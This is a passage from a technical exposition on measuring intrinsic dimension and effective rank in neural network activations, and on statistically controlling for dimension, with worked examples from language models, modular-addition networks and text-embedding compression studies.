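In 50 dimensions, the neighbourhood of a point is nearly as large as the whole cloud. Most points also lie close to the surface, so much of the neighbourhood is empty space outside the cloud. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly with distance than it would at constant density, which makes the cloud look lower-dimensional. More data helps very little, because halving the distance between neighbours takes about 10¹⁵ times as many points. The error also shrinks the estimated differences in dimension between high-dimensional clouds, as happens with the participation ratio in small samples.

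### A curve with intrinsic dimension 1 and effective rank 100

Suppose each point has the 2*m* coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos *mt*, sin *mt*. As *t* runs from 0 to 2π, the point traces a closed curve. The curve is a circle when *m* = 1, and its intrinsic dimension is 1 for every *m*.

If *t* is uniformly random, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and no two coordinates correlate. The spectrum therefore consists of 2*m* equal eigenvalues, and the participation ratio is 2*m*. With *m* = 50, the curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 100. For the long, thin sheet described earlier, the participation ratio is instead lower than the intrinsic dimension.

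An estimator returns 1 only if the sample is dense enough. With 5,000 random points and *m* = 50, most points have neighbours close by on the same stretch of the curve. With a few dozen points, most pairs are about equally far apart, and the estimate is well above 1.

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank are therefore not interchangeable as controls. The typical cosine between two random points on the curve is 0.71 when *m* is 1 and 0.10 when *m* is 50. The two curves have the same intrinsic dimension, so a researcher who controlled only for that might look for another explanation of this sevenfold difference, which comes entirely from the spectrum. Controlling only for the participation ratio can fail for properties of neighbourhoods. A 100-dimensional Gaussian ball has the same participation ratio as the curve with *m* = 50, but its points have no close neighbours.

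Researchers can report both the TwoNN estimate and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance, as Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) do in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*. When they varied the width of an image network over two orders of magnitude and kept the data fixed, both measures grew slowly and stayed far below the width.

### Estimates that rise where dimension cannot

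Many studies report that intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers of a network and falls over the later ones, and some interpret the rise as the formation of abstract concepts. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise.

Their proof uses pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel estimator and GRIDE are all designed to estimate. The pointwise dimension at a point is the limit of ln *P*(*r*) / ln *r* as *r* shrinks to zero, where *P*(*r*) is the probability that a random data point falls within a ball of radius *r* around that point. On a smooth sheet, *P*(*r*) shrinks in proportion to *r*², so the limit is 2.

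A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor *L*. It sends everything within *r*/*L* of an input to within *r* of the corresponding output, so the ball of radius *r* around the output holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius *r*/*L* around the input. The factor *L* has no effect on the dimension in the limit of small *r*, so the output of a Lipschitz layer can have the same dimension as its input or a lower one, but not a higher one.

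Nearly all the standard parts of a network are Lipschitz, including weighted sums, the usual non-linear functions, pooling and normalisation. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a language model, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded, so the theorem applies to language models on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem also covers data that lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each kind of object in a set of photographs. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated dimension separately for each kind of object in an image classifier, the estimates still rose over the layers.

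For language models, they prove that the dimension is exactly zero in every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable, and each prompt gives only finitely many activation vectors. Any vector that occurs therefore has some positive probability *c*. A ball of radius *r* around that vector has probability at least *c*, however small *r* is, and ln *c* / ln *r* tends to zero as *r* shrinks. They do not extend this result to images, which they treat as samples from a continuous range of possible scenes.

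Both theorems concern the limit of vanishing distance, which no finite sample reaches. If a layer stretched a sheet of paper to a thousand times its original thickness, the sheet's true dimension would stay at 3, but an estimate from the same number of points could rise from 2 to 3. The theorems show that a rising estimate cannot mean a rising number of underlying coordinates, but it may still reflect a real change of shape at the scale of the sample.

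Schulte and Rügamer looked for that change in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They gave each model 10,000 Wikipedia passages and took the last token's activation vector at every layer. They then averaged six GRIDE estimates, each based on the ratio of the distances to two neighbours, from the second and first up to the 64th and 32nd. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For instance, adding 1 to distances of 1.0 and 1.2 lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1. If the median ratio fell this way, the estimate would rise from 3.8 to 7.3. In later layers, the far distances grew slightly faster and the estimates fell.

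Layer width could not explain the pattern, because it was 4,096 throughout. The average cosine between vectors stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. Vector lengths grew much as the neighbour distances did, but length alone is not enough to explain the pattern, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves all the distance ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks, the lengths mostly shrank over the layers.

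The intrinsic-dimension estimates matched the entropy of the spectrum most closely. Schulte and Rügamer computed this entropy from the eigenvalues of the centred activations, so it is the logarithm of the entropy rank. It rose and fell with the estimates in the language models, and they found a similar correspondence in image networks. They conclude that the estimates reflect how widely variance spreads over linear directions and recommend reporting entropy alongside them.

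This conclusion is plausible but not established, because the evidence is only that two curves have similar shapes when plotted against depth. Any two quantities that rise and then fall over the layers will look related. The closed-curve example also shows that intrinsic dimension and effective rank can differ completely. Still, researchers comparing layers cannot assume that an intrinsic-dimension estimate adds information beyond effective rank.

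### The Patnaik-Pearson dimension

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) gives a calculation that suggests why nearest-neighbour estimates might follow the spectrum. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two points is a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables, with weights proportional to the variances along the principal directions. Patnaik showed in 1949 that such a sum behaves roughly like a sum of ν equally weighted terms, where ν is the cloud's participation ratio. Under this approximation, a point's second-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/ν) times as far away as its nearest, so TwoNN gives roughly ν. The approximation can hold only for limited samples, because with unlimited points the intrinsic dimension of a Gaussian cloud is the number of directions with nonzero variance.

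Hadfield's Patnaik-Pearson dimension applies the participation-ratio formula to the singular values of the centred data instead of the eigenvalues. For eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, it gives 4.25, while the participation ratio is 2.98. Its derivation therefore supports the participation ratio more directly than it supports the new measure.

Despite its name, the Patnaik-Pearson dimension is a form of effective rank. It depends only on the spectrum, and it equals 2*m* for the closed curve. Hadfield calls it a global measure and contrasts it with TwoNN on 1,000 points in a plane, where it gives 1.514 and TwoNN gives 1.942. The Patnaik-Pearson dimension also varies greatly with sample size. For token vectors from BERT, an early language model of width 768, it rose from about 11% of the width with 100 tokens to 85% with 10,000.

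Hadfield also followed random sets of tokens through two models. In BERT, the value fell steadily from about 380 to 120. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it dropped from about 1,200 to 200 in the early layers and recovered to about 500 by the end. Schulte and Rügamer, who used different models and real passages of text, found that their estimates rose in the early layers. The difference could come from the models, the inputs or the measure.

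### Data that form no manifold

Nearest-neighbour methods all assume that the points are a random sample from a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. Kam and colleagues studied a case where this assumption fails. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime *p*, which works like adding hours on a clock with *p* hours. An exact solution places the numbers at *p* equally spaced values of *t* on a closed curve whose coordinates are cosines and sines of *t* at some or all of the possible frequencies.

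These points form an orbit: a rotation can carry any one of them to any other while mapping the whole set onto itself. Every point therefore has the same list of distances to the rest. The points for the numbers a given step above and below any number are equally far from that number's point, so its two nearest neighbours are at the same distance and *r*₂/*r*₁ is exactly 1. The logarithm of this ratio is 0 for every point, so TwoNN cannot fit a line.

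Adding noise breaks the ties and produces an estimate, but the estimate depends on the amount of noise. The table lists the estimates for *p* = 47 with a single frequency and for 1,500 random points on a torus.

| Size of noise | Orbit | Torus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 2.20 |

On the orbit, reducing the noise tenfold brings the ratios ten times closer to 1 and makes the estimate ten times larger, with no plateau over this range. For a trained network of width 64 that solved the task perfectly, the estimate was 68, more than the layer's 64 dimensions.

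The same problem can affect neuroscience experiments. If a researcher records head-direction cells at equally spaced angles, the average responses can form an orbit even though the underlying ring is continuous. Choosing the angles at random would avoid this. Kam and colleagues recommend two checks before interpreting an estimate as a dimension. The ratios should vary from point to point as the TwoNN formula predicts, and the estimate should stay stable when the scale changes.

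## Ways to control for dimension, and when a control is wrong

Once researchers have estimated dimension, they can use it to check a geometric claim in four ways. They can remove its influence by calculation, compare only point clouds of equal dimension, compare the data with random points that have the same spectrum, or alter the geometric property while holding dimension fixed. These methods test different things, so a claim can pass one and fail another.

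### Partial correlation and regression

Take a set of networks, each with a geometric property G, a behaviour B and a dimension D. To compute the partial correlation of G and B, fit a straight line that predicts G from D, and keep each network's residual, which is how far its G lies above or below the line. Do the same for B, then correlate the two sets of residuals. A positive result means that networks with a higher G than their dimension predicts also tend to have a higher B than their dimension predicts. With a single control variable, the three ordinary correlations are enough:

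*r*(GB given D) = [*r*(GB) − *r*(GD) × *r*(BD)] / √[(1 − *r*(GD)²)(1 − *r*(BD)²)].

Suppose G and B correlate at 0.60, G and dimension (D) at 0.80, and B and D at 0.75. On its own, the correlation of 0.60 would be a strong finding, since G accounts for 36% of the variation in B. But 0.80 × 0.75 is also 0.60, so the partial correlation between G and B, controlling for D, is exactly 0, and G does not help predict B once D is known. If G and B had correlated at 0.75 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.38.

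A researcher can also control for dimension by using regression to predict B from G and D together. The coefficient on G is the amount B changes per unit of G among networks of equal dimension, and it is zero whenever the partial correlation between B and G, controlling for D, is zero.

A control variable can also be categorical. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, controlled for layer by giving each layer its own yes-or-no variable, which amounts to subtracting the layer's average. The intrinsic dimension of their activation differences had a correlation of 0.33 with steering success when they controlled for dataset, but only 0.07 when they controlled for layer. Most of the apparent link with dimension therefore came from differences between layers.

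### What a noisy estimate of dimension leaves behind

The calculation above assumes a perfect measurement of D. Real estimates contain error, and their reliability is the share of their variance that reflects true differences between networks. Random error multiplies every correlation with D by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.7 this factor is 0.84, so the correlation of G with D falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and that of B with D from 0.75 to 0.63. Their product falls from 0.60 to 0.42, and the partial correlation is 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. The control therefore removes only about half of the original 0.60 correlation, even though G and B are related only through dimension.

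| Reliability of the dimension estimate | Partial correlation of G and B |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

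Collecting more cases makes this worse. A partial correlation of 0.31 passes a 5% significance test with a little over 40 networks, and with 400 it would look conclusive. Measuring D more accurately helps. One can also estimate the reliability, for instance by computing each network's dimension on two separate halves of the inputs and correlating the results, and then correct for it. In the example, dividing 0.42 by 0.7 restores the 0.60. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build measurement error into the analysis.

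These corrections deal only with random error. If G depends on the spectrum and the researcher controls for a TwoNN estimate, much of dimension's influence could remain even if the estimate were perfectly repeatable.

### Comparison at matched dimension

Matching does not assume a linear relationship. The researcher looks for networks, layers or inputs with the same dimension but different values of G, and checks whether B still differs.

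Matching on dimension requires the groups being compared to overlap in dimension, and they may not. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared measures of how similarly a language model represents different languages. One measure first reduces the activations to the principal components that explain 98% of the variance. Every model with a high score had 2 such components at its highest-scoring layer, and every model with a low score had at least 20, so no high-scoring model can be matched to a low-scoring model of equal dimension. A regression on these data would still give an estimate, but only by assuming that the fitted line holds across the gap.

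Where there is no natural overlap, a researcher can sometimes create it by cutting the data down. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) did this with brain scans to test whether the number of brain regions in the data contributed to a disagreement between two measures of distance. The researchers drew 30 random subsets of the regions at each size, from 90% down to 10%, and used the same subset for every person. On structural scans, the two measures' rankings of what mattered for a classifier's decisions correlated at 0.759 with all regions and 0.807 with a fifth of them, so dimension explains only a little of the disagreement.

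Two clouds with the same effective rank can still differ in ways that affect behaviour. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the eigenvalues change from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8. The entropy rank, computed from the eigenvalues, rises from 1.38 to 1.96. The paper shows that the same rise can help or harm a fixed readout (a rule that extracts an answer from the activations), depending on how the information the readout needs is divided between the strong and weak directions.

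### Random points with the same spectrum

The third method, the covariance-matched null, needs only one cloud. The researcher draws Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as the data, computes G on them, and repeats this many times to find the range of values that the spectrum alone produces. This method suits claims such as "the concepts in this layer are unusually far apart". If the data's G lies within that range, then, as Quigley puts it, the result is indistinguishable from an effect of the covariance "at the power of this test". A test with more data might still detect a difference.

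The random points have the same effective rank as the data under every definition, apart from sampling error, but their intrinsic dimension can be very different, as it is for the closed curve and the 100-dimensional ball. If neighbourhood density differs between the data and the random points, the data have structure that the spectrum doesn't capture, but that structure could be just the difference in intrinsic dimension.

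The method also doesn't use B, so it can't show whether G is related to behaviour. G may be far above its null value yet have no bearing on what the network does, or it may match the null and still predict behaviour, because the spectrum itself may predict behaviour. To test a claim about behaviour, one can compute how far each network's G exceeds its own null value and correlate that excess with B.

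### Changing the property while dimension stays fixed

An experiment can separate G from dimension directly. Feng and Li (2026) did this in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* for a property of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. A matrix describes how each head maps its input to its output. In some heads, applying the matrix twice gives nearly the same result as applying it once, apart from a change of scale. Feng and Li scored this property from 0 to 1 and asked whether it was a by-product of the matrix's spectrum.

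In one experiment, researchers scrambled how each head's reading directions connect to its writing directions. This left the singular values, the rank, the spaces the head reads from and writes to, and the angles between those spaces unchanged. Across all 7,304 heads in nine models, the median score fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001, and the trained arrangement scored higher than the scrambled ones in 98.6% of heads. The singular values therefore cannot explain the property. However, the experiment examines weights instead of activations, and it measures only the property itself. Showing that the property matters for behaviour would also require running the scrambled models and measuring their output.

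Such a test also needs a comparison with a random change of the same size that leaves G unchanged, because almost any large change inside a network will damage its output.

Researchers can also fix dimension during training. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) added a penalty that pushed the activations of small networks learning modular addition towards a target dimension of 8, 16, 32 or 64. Networks with higher targets kept a higher effective dimension, most clearly in the deepest layer. A researcher could use the same penalty to hold dimension constant across networks that differ in G.

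### Mediators and common effects

The worked example with a partial correlation of 0 treated dimension as a confounder, but the same numbers arise when dimension is a mediator. In that case, the separation of a network's concepts might correlate with dimension at 0.80, and dimension with accuracy at 0.75. If separation improves accuracy only by raising dimension, separation and accuracy correlate at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The partial correlation is again 0, even though separation improves accuracy. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* therefore argues that researchers must propose and defend a causal structure before choosing their controls.

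Cinelli and colleagues distinguish the total effect of a cause from its direct effect. The total effect of separation on accuracy includes any effect it has by raising dimension, so a researcher who wants to estimate it should not control for dimension. The direct effect is the effect separation would have if dimension were held constant. Controlling for dimension is appropriate for estimating it, provided that nothing unmeasured influences both dimension and accuracy. This condition is hard to meet in neural networks because training settings such as batch size can influence both.

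Controlling for a common effect of two variables is a worse mistake, because it can create a correlation where there was none. Cinelli and colleagues give an example from infant mortality. Babies born to smokers die more often than other babies overall, but less often among those with low birth weight. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do more dangerous conditions such as birth defects. A small baby whose mother does not smoke is more likely to have one of those conditions, so smoking looks protective among small babies.

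The same can happen with dimension. Suppose separation and longer training both raise dimension, longer training also improves accuracy, and separation has no effect on accuracy. Among networks of equal dimension, those with well-separated concepts will tend to have trained for less time, so they will be less accurate. If separation and accuracy each correlate with dimension at 0.60 and not at all with each other, their partial correlation controlling for dimension is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. Someone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that separating concepts considerably reduces accuracy.

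### When dimension is part of the mechanism

Dimension may be a mediator, which is a serious objection to controlling for it at all. A space of 50 dimensions can hold only 50 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that keeps 100 concepts perpendicular must use at least 100 dimensions. The claim that such separation helps therefore implies that the network needs the extra dimensions. Comparing networks of equal dimension removes much of the variation that the claim is about, so a null result is weak evidence against it.

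Experiments also provide evidence that the spectrum affects what a network does. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) studied attention sinks, which occur when much of a language model's attention goes to one token, often the first, whether or not it is relevant. They changed only the singular values of a layer's activations, after that layer had computed its attention, and kept the mean, principal directions and total variance fixed. In three models, this changed the sinks in later layers more than equally large random changes to the spectrum did. Sinks became weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and stronger in GPT-OSS. The statistical evidence in each model is modest, with *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05. The edits also altered the shape of the whole spectrum, so they do not isolate effective rank, but the results make it hard to dismiss dimension as merely a nuisance variable.

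If separating concepts improves accuracy by raising dimension, the claim should be stated as one about dimension. "Networks do better when their activations occupy more dimensions" is a legitimate hypothesis, but it makes different predictions from "networks do better when they separate their concepts". If dimension is what matters, raising it by any other means should help about as much, and separating the concepts without raising it should do nothing. Researchers could test the first prediction with the training penalty in *How to Tame Grokking*. A researcher who believes that separation raises dimension and that higher dimension improves accuracy needs evidence for both links, and the correlation of 0.60 between separation and accuracy is not evidence for either.

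### Near-collinear predictors and curved relations

When G and D are almost the same quantity, controlling for D removes most of the variance in G. At a correlation of 0.98, only 4% of the variance in G is independent of D, and the standard error of G's regression coefficient is about five times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Small errors in the measured correlations can then change the sign of the result. Suppose D correlates with G at 0.98 and with B at 0.60. The partial correlation between G and B, controlling for D, is −0.11 if G and B correlate at 0.57, and 0.26 if they correlate at 0.63. Few studies measure correlations precisely enough to distinguish 0.57 from 0.63.

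More data can help separate the effects of G and D if the two merely happen to be correlated, but not if one is nearly a function of the other. For example, the average squared cosine is nearly a function of the participation ratio, so it hardly varies when the participation ratio is fixed, and we can't estimate its separate effect from any set of networks.

Partial correlation also removes only linear relations. Suppose six networks have participation ratios of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Their average squared cosine is one over the participation ratio, and their accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling. Both are exact functions of dimension, so a proper control should leave no correlation between them. Yet controlling for the participation ratio strengthens the spurious correlation from −0.91 to −0.95.

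Controlling for the logarithm of the participation ratio solves the problem here, because the logarithm predicts accuracy perfectly and leaves no residual to correlate. More generally, one can replace all values with their ranks before computing the partial correlation, which gives the partial Spearman correlation. This works for any relation that only rises or only falls, but not for one that rises and then falls, as dimension often does over the layers of a network.

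### Pooled and within-group correlations in 15 African languages

Cases often come in groups, such as layers, model families or languages. A pooled correlation ignores the groups and mixes two relations, one between the group averages and one among the members of each group. If η² is the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups, then

pooled *r* = √(η²_G × η²_B) × between-group *r* + √((1 − η²_G)(1 − η²_B)) × within-group *r*.

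*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Ogunade tested whether the geometry of a model's activations can identify the inputs worth passing to a more expensive model. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test set had 600 examples in each of 15 African languages, 9,000 in all. The benchmark also covers English, French and Swahili, but Ogunade excluded these because the models' training data overlapped with them. Of the 1,050 English examples, 1,047 appeared word for word in the older benchmark that the training data came from.

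B was the gain in the probability of the correct answer when a larger model, mDeBERTa, replaced a small one, MiniLM. For G, Ogunade treated each example's token vectors as a small cloud and computed three statistics at three layers of three models, giving 27 features. Effective rank was the entropy rank from eigenvalues. Spectral concentration was the largest direction's share of the variance, which is the reciprocal of stable rank. Angular dispersion measured how much the token vectors differ in direction, and was calculated as 1 minus the length of their average after rescaling each to length 1.

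All the correlations were partial Spearman correlations that controlled for the small model's confidence, the number of tokens, and how finely the model splits words into tokens. For the within-language figures, Ogunade computed the correlation separately in each of the 15 languages and combined the results. The last two columns below therefore differ in whether they control for language, not dimension.

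| Feature of mDeBERTa | Variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |
| Spectral concentration, layer 12 | 3% | +0.044 | +0.099 |

Choosing features by their pooled correlations would have meant keeping angular dispersion and discarding effective rank, even though effective rank has the stronger relation within languages. The formula accounts for the first change. About 13% of the variance in B lies between languages, so differences between languages could contribute up to 0.31 to the pooled correlation for angular dispersion, enough to produce nearly all of it.

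The change in effective rank's correlation is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, differences between languages could move the pooled correlation by only about 0.07, too little to bring −0.127 up to −0.009. This check is rough because the formula is exact only for ordinary correlations, but it suggests that the other controls also contributed. Token counts and word splitting may relate to effective rank differently across languages than within them, and the pooled analysis fits one relation to all 15 languages.

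The within-language result for effective rank is stable but small. It had the same sign in 12 of the 15 languages, stayed between −0.138 and −0.117 when Ogunade left out any one language, and averaged −0.122 in random quarters of the data. It accounts for under 2% of the variation in ranks. Ogunade computed effective rank over the tokens of a single input, so the number of tokens limits it, and a statistical control for length may not completely remove that dependence.

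Ogunade also tested a more general rule, that the more a feature varies between languages, the more pooling inflates its correlation. Across the 27 features, the correlation between these two quantities was 0.415 (*p* = 0.032). But it was 0.917 in one model and 0.133 in each of the other two, and a confidence interval from resampling included zero. In all three models, though, angular dispersion varied most between languages and effective rank varied least.

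None of this made the geometry useful for its original purpose. In the 11 languages where the small model beat chance, running the larger model on every input gave 57.7% accuracy. Every method tested for selecting inputs by geometry, confidence or both gave lower accuracy, although a perfect selection would have reached 68.8%.

### Few models, and results that are not significant

Grouping also reduces the number of independent cases. Ogunade found mDeBERTa 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a still larger model. Resampling individual examples gave a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, but resampling whole languages first gave −3.5 to 8.3, which includes zero. The second interval is the right one for a claim about languages in general, because the study has 9,000 examples but only 15 languages.

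Studies that compare models have the same problem with smaller samples. Holmström and colleagues had 21 models from five families, but estimated that the effective sample size for comparisons between families was closer to five. They correlated their measures with how well a model trained on a task in English performs it in other languages. One measure, which compares how individual units respond to the same sentence in two languages, had a correlation of 0.84 with this transfer, both before and after controlling for model size. The correlation was no longer significant when they compared it with correlations from repeatedly shuffling the transfer scores within each family (*p* = 0.40). Another measure, based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, was significant in the same test (*p* = 0.014).

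There are too few models to rule out a relation between the first measure and transfer within families. Each family has only a few models, and the family with a single model contributes nothing to the shuffle. Even if all 21 models were independent, a partial correlation of exactly 0 with one control would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.44. The interval would be about −0.28 to 0.28 with 52 models and −0.96 to 0.96 with five.

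Large samples can mislead in a similar way when researchers test many features. Ogunade's second version of B was whether the larger model changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Effective rank correlated with this at −0.027 within languages, which was not significant after correction for 27 features (*p* = 0.28). With 9,000 examples, the margin of error is about 0.02 either way, so the data favour a weak negative relation over none. The interval is more useful than the *p*-value because it implies that any correlation is probably no stronger than −0.05. Researchers who report that a geometric finding vanished under a control should likewise give the interval and say whether it excludes correlations large enough to matter.

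## Text embeddings: neighbourhood density and damage from compression

Text embeddings represent words, sentences or documents as vectors, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A search engine can compare a query's vector with those of its documents and return the closest documents. Shorter vectors save storage and time, and on average they reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders, the models that turn text into embeddings, on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the coordinates lowered performance by less than 10%.

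Loganathan and colleagues looked at individual items because an average can hide serious damage to some of them. They found a correlation between the density of an item's neighbourhood and the survival of its neighbours after compression. Controlling for local intrinsic dimension removed nearly all of this correlation in modern sentence encoders, but more than half of it remained in older word embeddings.

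### How the study measured damage

The compression keeps only the principal directions with the most variance. For MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 384 coordinates, the researchers found these directions from 8,000 sentences from film reviews, kept the first 64, and rescaled each shortened vector to length 1. They measured retention, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest after compression. MiniLM's average retention was 0.506 at 64 dimensions and 0.383 at 32.

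The study tested four sentence encoders on 872 film-review sentences. It cut MiniLM and GTE-small from 384 coordinates to 64, and MPNet and Nomic from 768 to 128. It also tested three older, static embeddings, which give each word one vector whatever its context. CBOW and SkipGram learned their vectors from fairy tales, and Random Indexing built its vectors from statistics on which words occur together. For each of these, the study used 1,500 words from a vocabulary of about 18,000 and cut 200 coordinates to 32. Every embedding shrank to about a sixth of its width.

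The researchers measured density before compression, as an embedding's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours. Word frequency could affect both density and retention, so they controlled for it in every correlation. For sentences, they used the average rarity of the words, based on counts within the 872 sentences. That is a small sample for estimating word rarity, so frequency probably still influences the correlations somewhat.

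### The correlation before and after the control

The researchers estimated dimension around each item by applying the Levina-Bickel estimator to its 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives partial correlations with retention, controlling for frequency.

| Embedding | Density | Density, controlling for dimension | Dimension, controlling for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.498 | 0.278 | −0.048 |
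| SkipGram | 0.541 | 0.296 | −0.124 |
| Random Indexing | 0.666 | 0.466 | −0.224 |
| MiniLM | 0.416 | 0.025 | −0.390 |
| GTE-small | 0.364 | 0.046 | −0.386 |
| MPNet | 0.485 | 0.091 | −0.315 |
| Nomic | 0.430 | 0.005 | −0.358 |

After the control, the 95% confidence interval for MiniLM runs from −0.044 to 0.094, so any remaining correlation with density is weak. Dimension keeps a clear negative correlation, meaning sentences in higher-dimensional neighbourhoods lose more of their neighbours.

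The contrast between sentence encoders and static embeddings is less robust for SkipGram than for the other two static models. Controlling for raw frequency instead of its logarithm lowered SkipGram's density correlation from 0.296 to 0.134 and strengthened its dimension correlation from −0.124 to −0.217. Dimension then became the better predictor, as it is in the sentence encoders.

The estimates also cover neighbourhoods of different relative size. Fifty neighbours are about 6% of the 872 sentences but only 0.3% of CBOW's 18,210 words. This difference doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because density in CBOW still had a correlation of 0.341 when the estimate used 1,000 neighbours, or about 5% of the vocabulary. But words and sentences differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from this study which of them matters.

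### Density and dimension come from the same distances

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine. Density therefore summarises the distances to an item's ten nearest neighbours, and the dimension estimate summarises the distances to the nearest 50, which include the same ten.

If a sentence's 50th neighbour has a cosine of 0.5 with it, and the number of neighbours grows with distance as the estimator assumes, the sentence's density will be about 0.69 if the local dimension is 10 and 0.61 if it is 20. Under this assumption, dimension determines density once the cosine with the 50th neighbour is fixed. Density still carries some information of its own, because doubling every distance lowers density but doesn't change the dimension estimate, which uses only ratios of distances.

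Statisticians call this kind of overlap mathematical coupling, which *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* describes as a risk whenever two variables share a source of variation. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts an example that Karl Pearson published in 1897. If three unrelated quantities vary equally in proportion to their averages, dividing the first two by the third gives two ratios that correlate at about 0.5.

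Some of the relation between density and dimension may be real. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that isolated points tend to have high local dimension. Calculating both measures from the same distances would produce the same pattern, so a correlation between them can't separate the two explanations.

From MiniLM's figures in the table, the partial-correlation formula gives a correlation of about −0.74 between density and dimension, so nearly half of the variance in density is independent of dimension, which is enough to test. The same calculation gives about −0.8 for CBOW, where density still correlates with damage after controlling for dimension. Shared distances alone therefore can't explain why density loses that correlation in MiniLM and keeps much of it in CBOW.

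Retention also depends on these distances, because an item loses a neighbour when compression makes a point outside its nearest ten closer than one inside. With a local dimension of 10, about 6 outside points are at most 5% farther away than the tenth neighbour. With a local dimension of 20, there are about 17. Local dimension is therefore close to a count of the outside points that could easily displace one of the ten. This makes it doubtful that dimension is a confounder in the usual sense of a separate cause of both density and retention. Controlling for dimension shows that density adds little information about retention once we know how many points lie near the neighbourhood's boundary.

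Two of the study's checks reduce the overlap between density and retention. In the first, the researchers computed density from the 11th to 30th neighbours, leaving out the nearest ten, which they used to measure retention. Density still correlated with retention, at 0.327 for MiniLM and 0.225 for GTE-small. But the 11th to 30th neighbours are among the 50 used to estimate dimension, so this density measure still overlaps with the control. In the second check, the researchers used density in MiniLM to predict retention in GTE-small, which shares no distances with it. The correlation was 0.184, about half the 0.364 within GTE-small, so density reflects something about the sentences that carries over between models.

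A stricter test of the control would split the other sentences into two random halves and compute density from one half and dimension from the other, so that chance closeness to a few sentences could not affect both measures. Estimating dimension from angles, as *ABID* (2020) does, could also reduce the overlap between the two measures.

### The number of neighbours changes the result

In MPNet, after controlling for estimated intrinsic dimension, the correlation between density and compression damage is 0.091 when the estimate uses 50 neighbours and 0.260 when it uses 10. Random error in the estimates may explain the difference. Under the estimator's own assumptions, the typical error at a single point is about 15% of the estimate with 50 neighbours and 38% with 10. A noisier control removes less of a confounder's influence, as Westfall and Yarkoni showed with ratings of temperature, so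 the correlation could remain at 0.260 even if controlling for an accurate estimate would remove nearly all of it.

The estimate from 50 neighbours relies more on the assumption of constant density, and *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) warns of high bias with many neighbours. If points thin out towards the edge of the neighbourhood, the estimate partly reflects that change in density, and controlling for the estimate may remove some of the relation between density and retention. The data don't show which figure is more accurate. Estimating the reliability of each version and correcting for it would at least show how much of the gap comes from noise.

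### Dimension also fades when other predictors enter

A single model then combined all the predictors. Two of the additions, retained energy and neighbourhood contrast, mattered most. Retained energy is the share of a centred vector's squared length that lies along the directions the compression keeps. Neighbourhood contrast is the average cosine with the ten nearest neighbours minus the average cosine with the next twenty. The table shows each predictor's partial correlation with retention, controlling for all the others.

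| Embedding | Density | Dimension | Retained energy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SkipGram | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Random Indexing | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| MiniLM | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GTE-small | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
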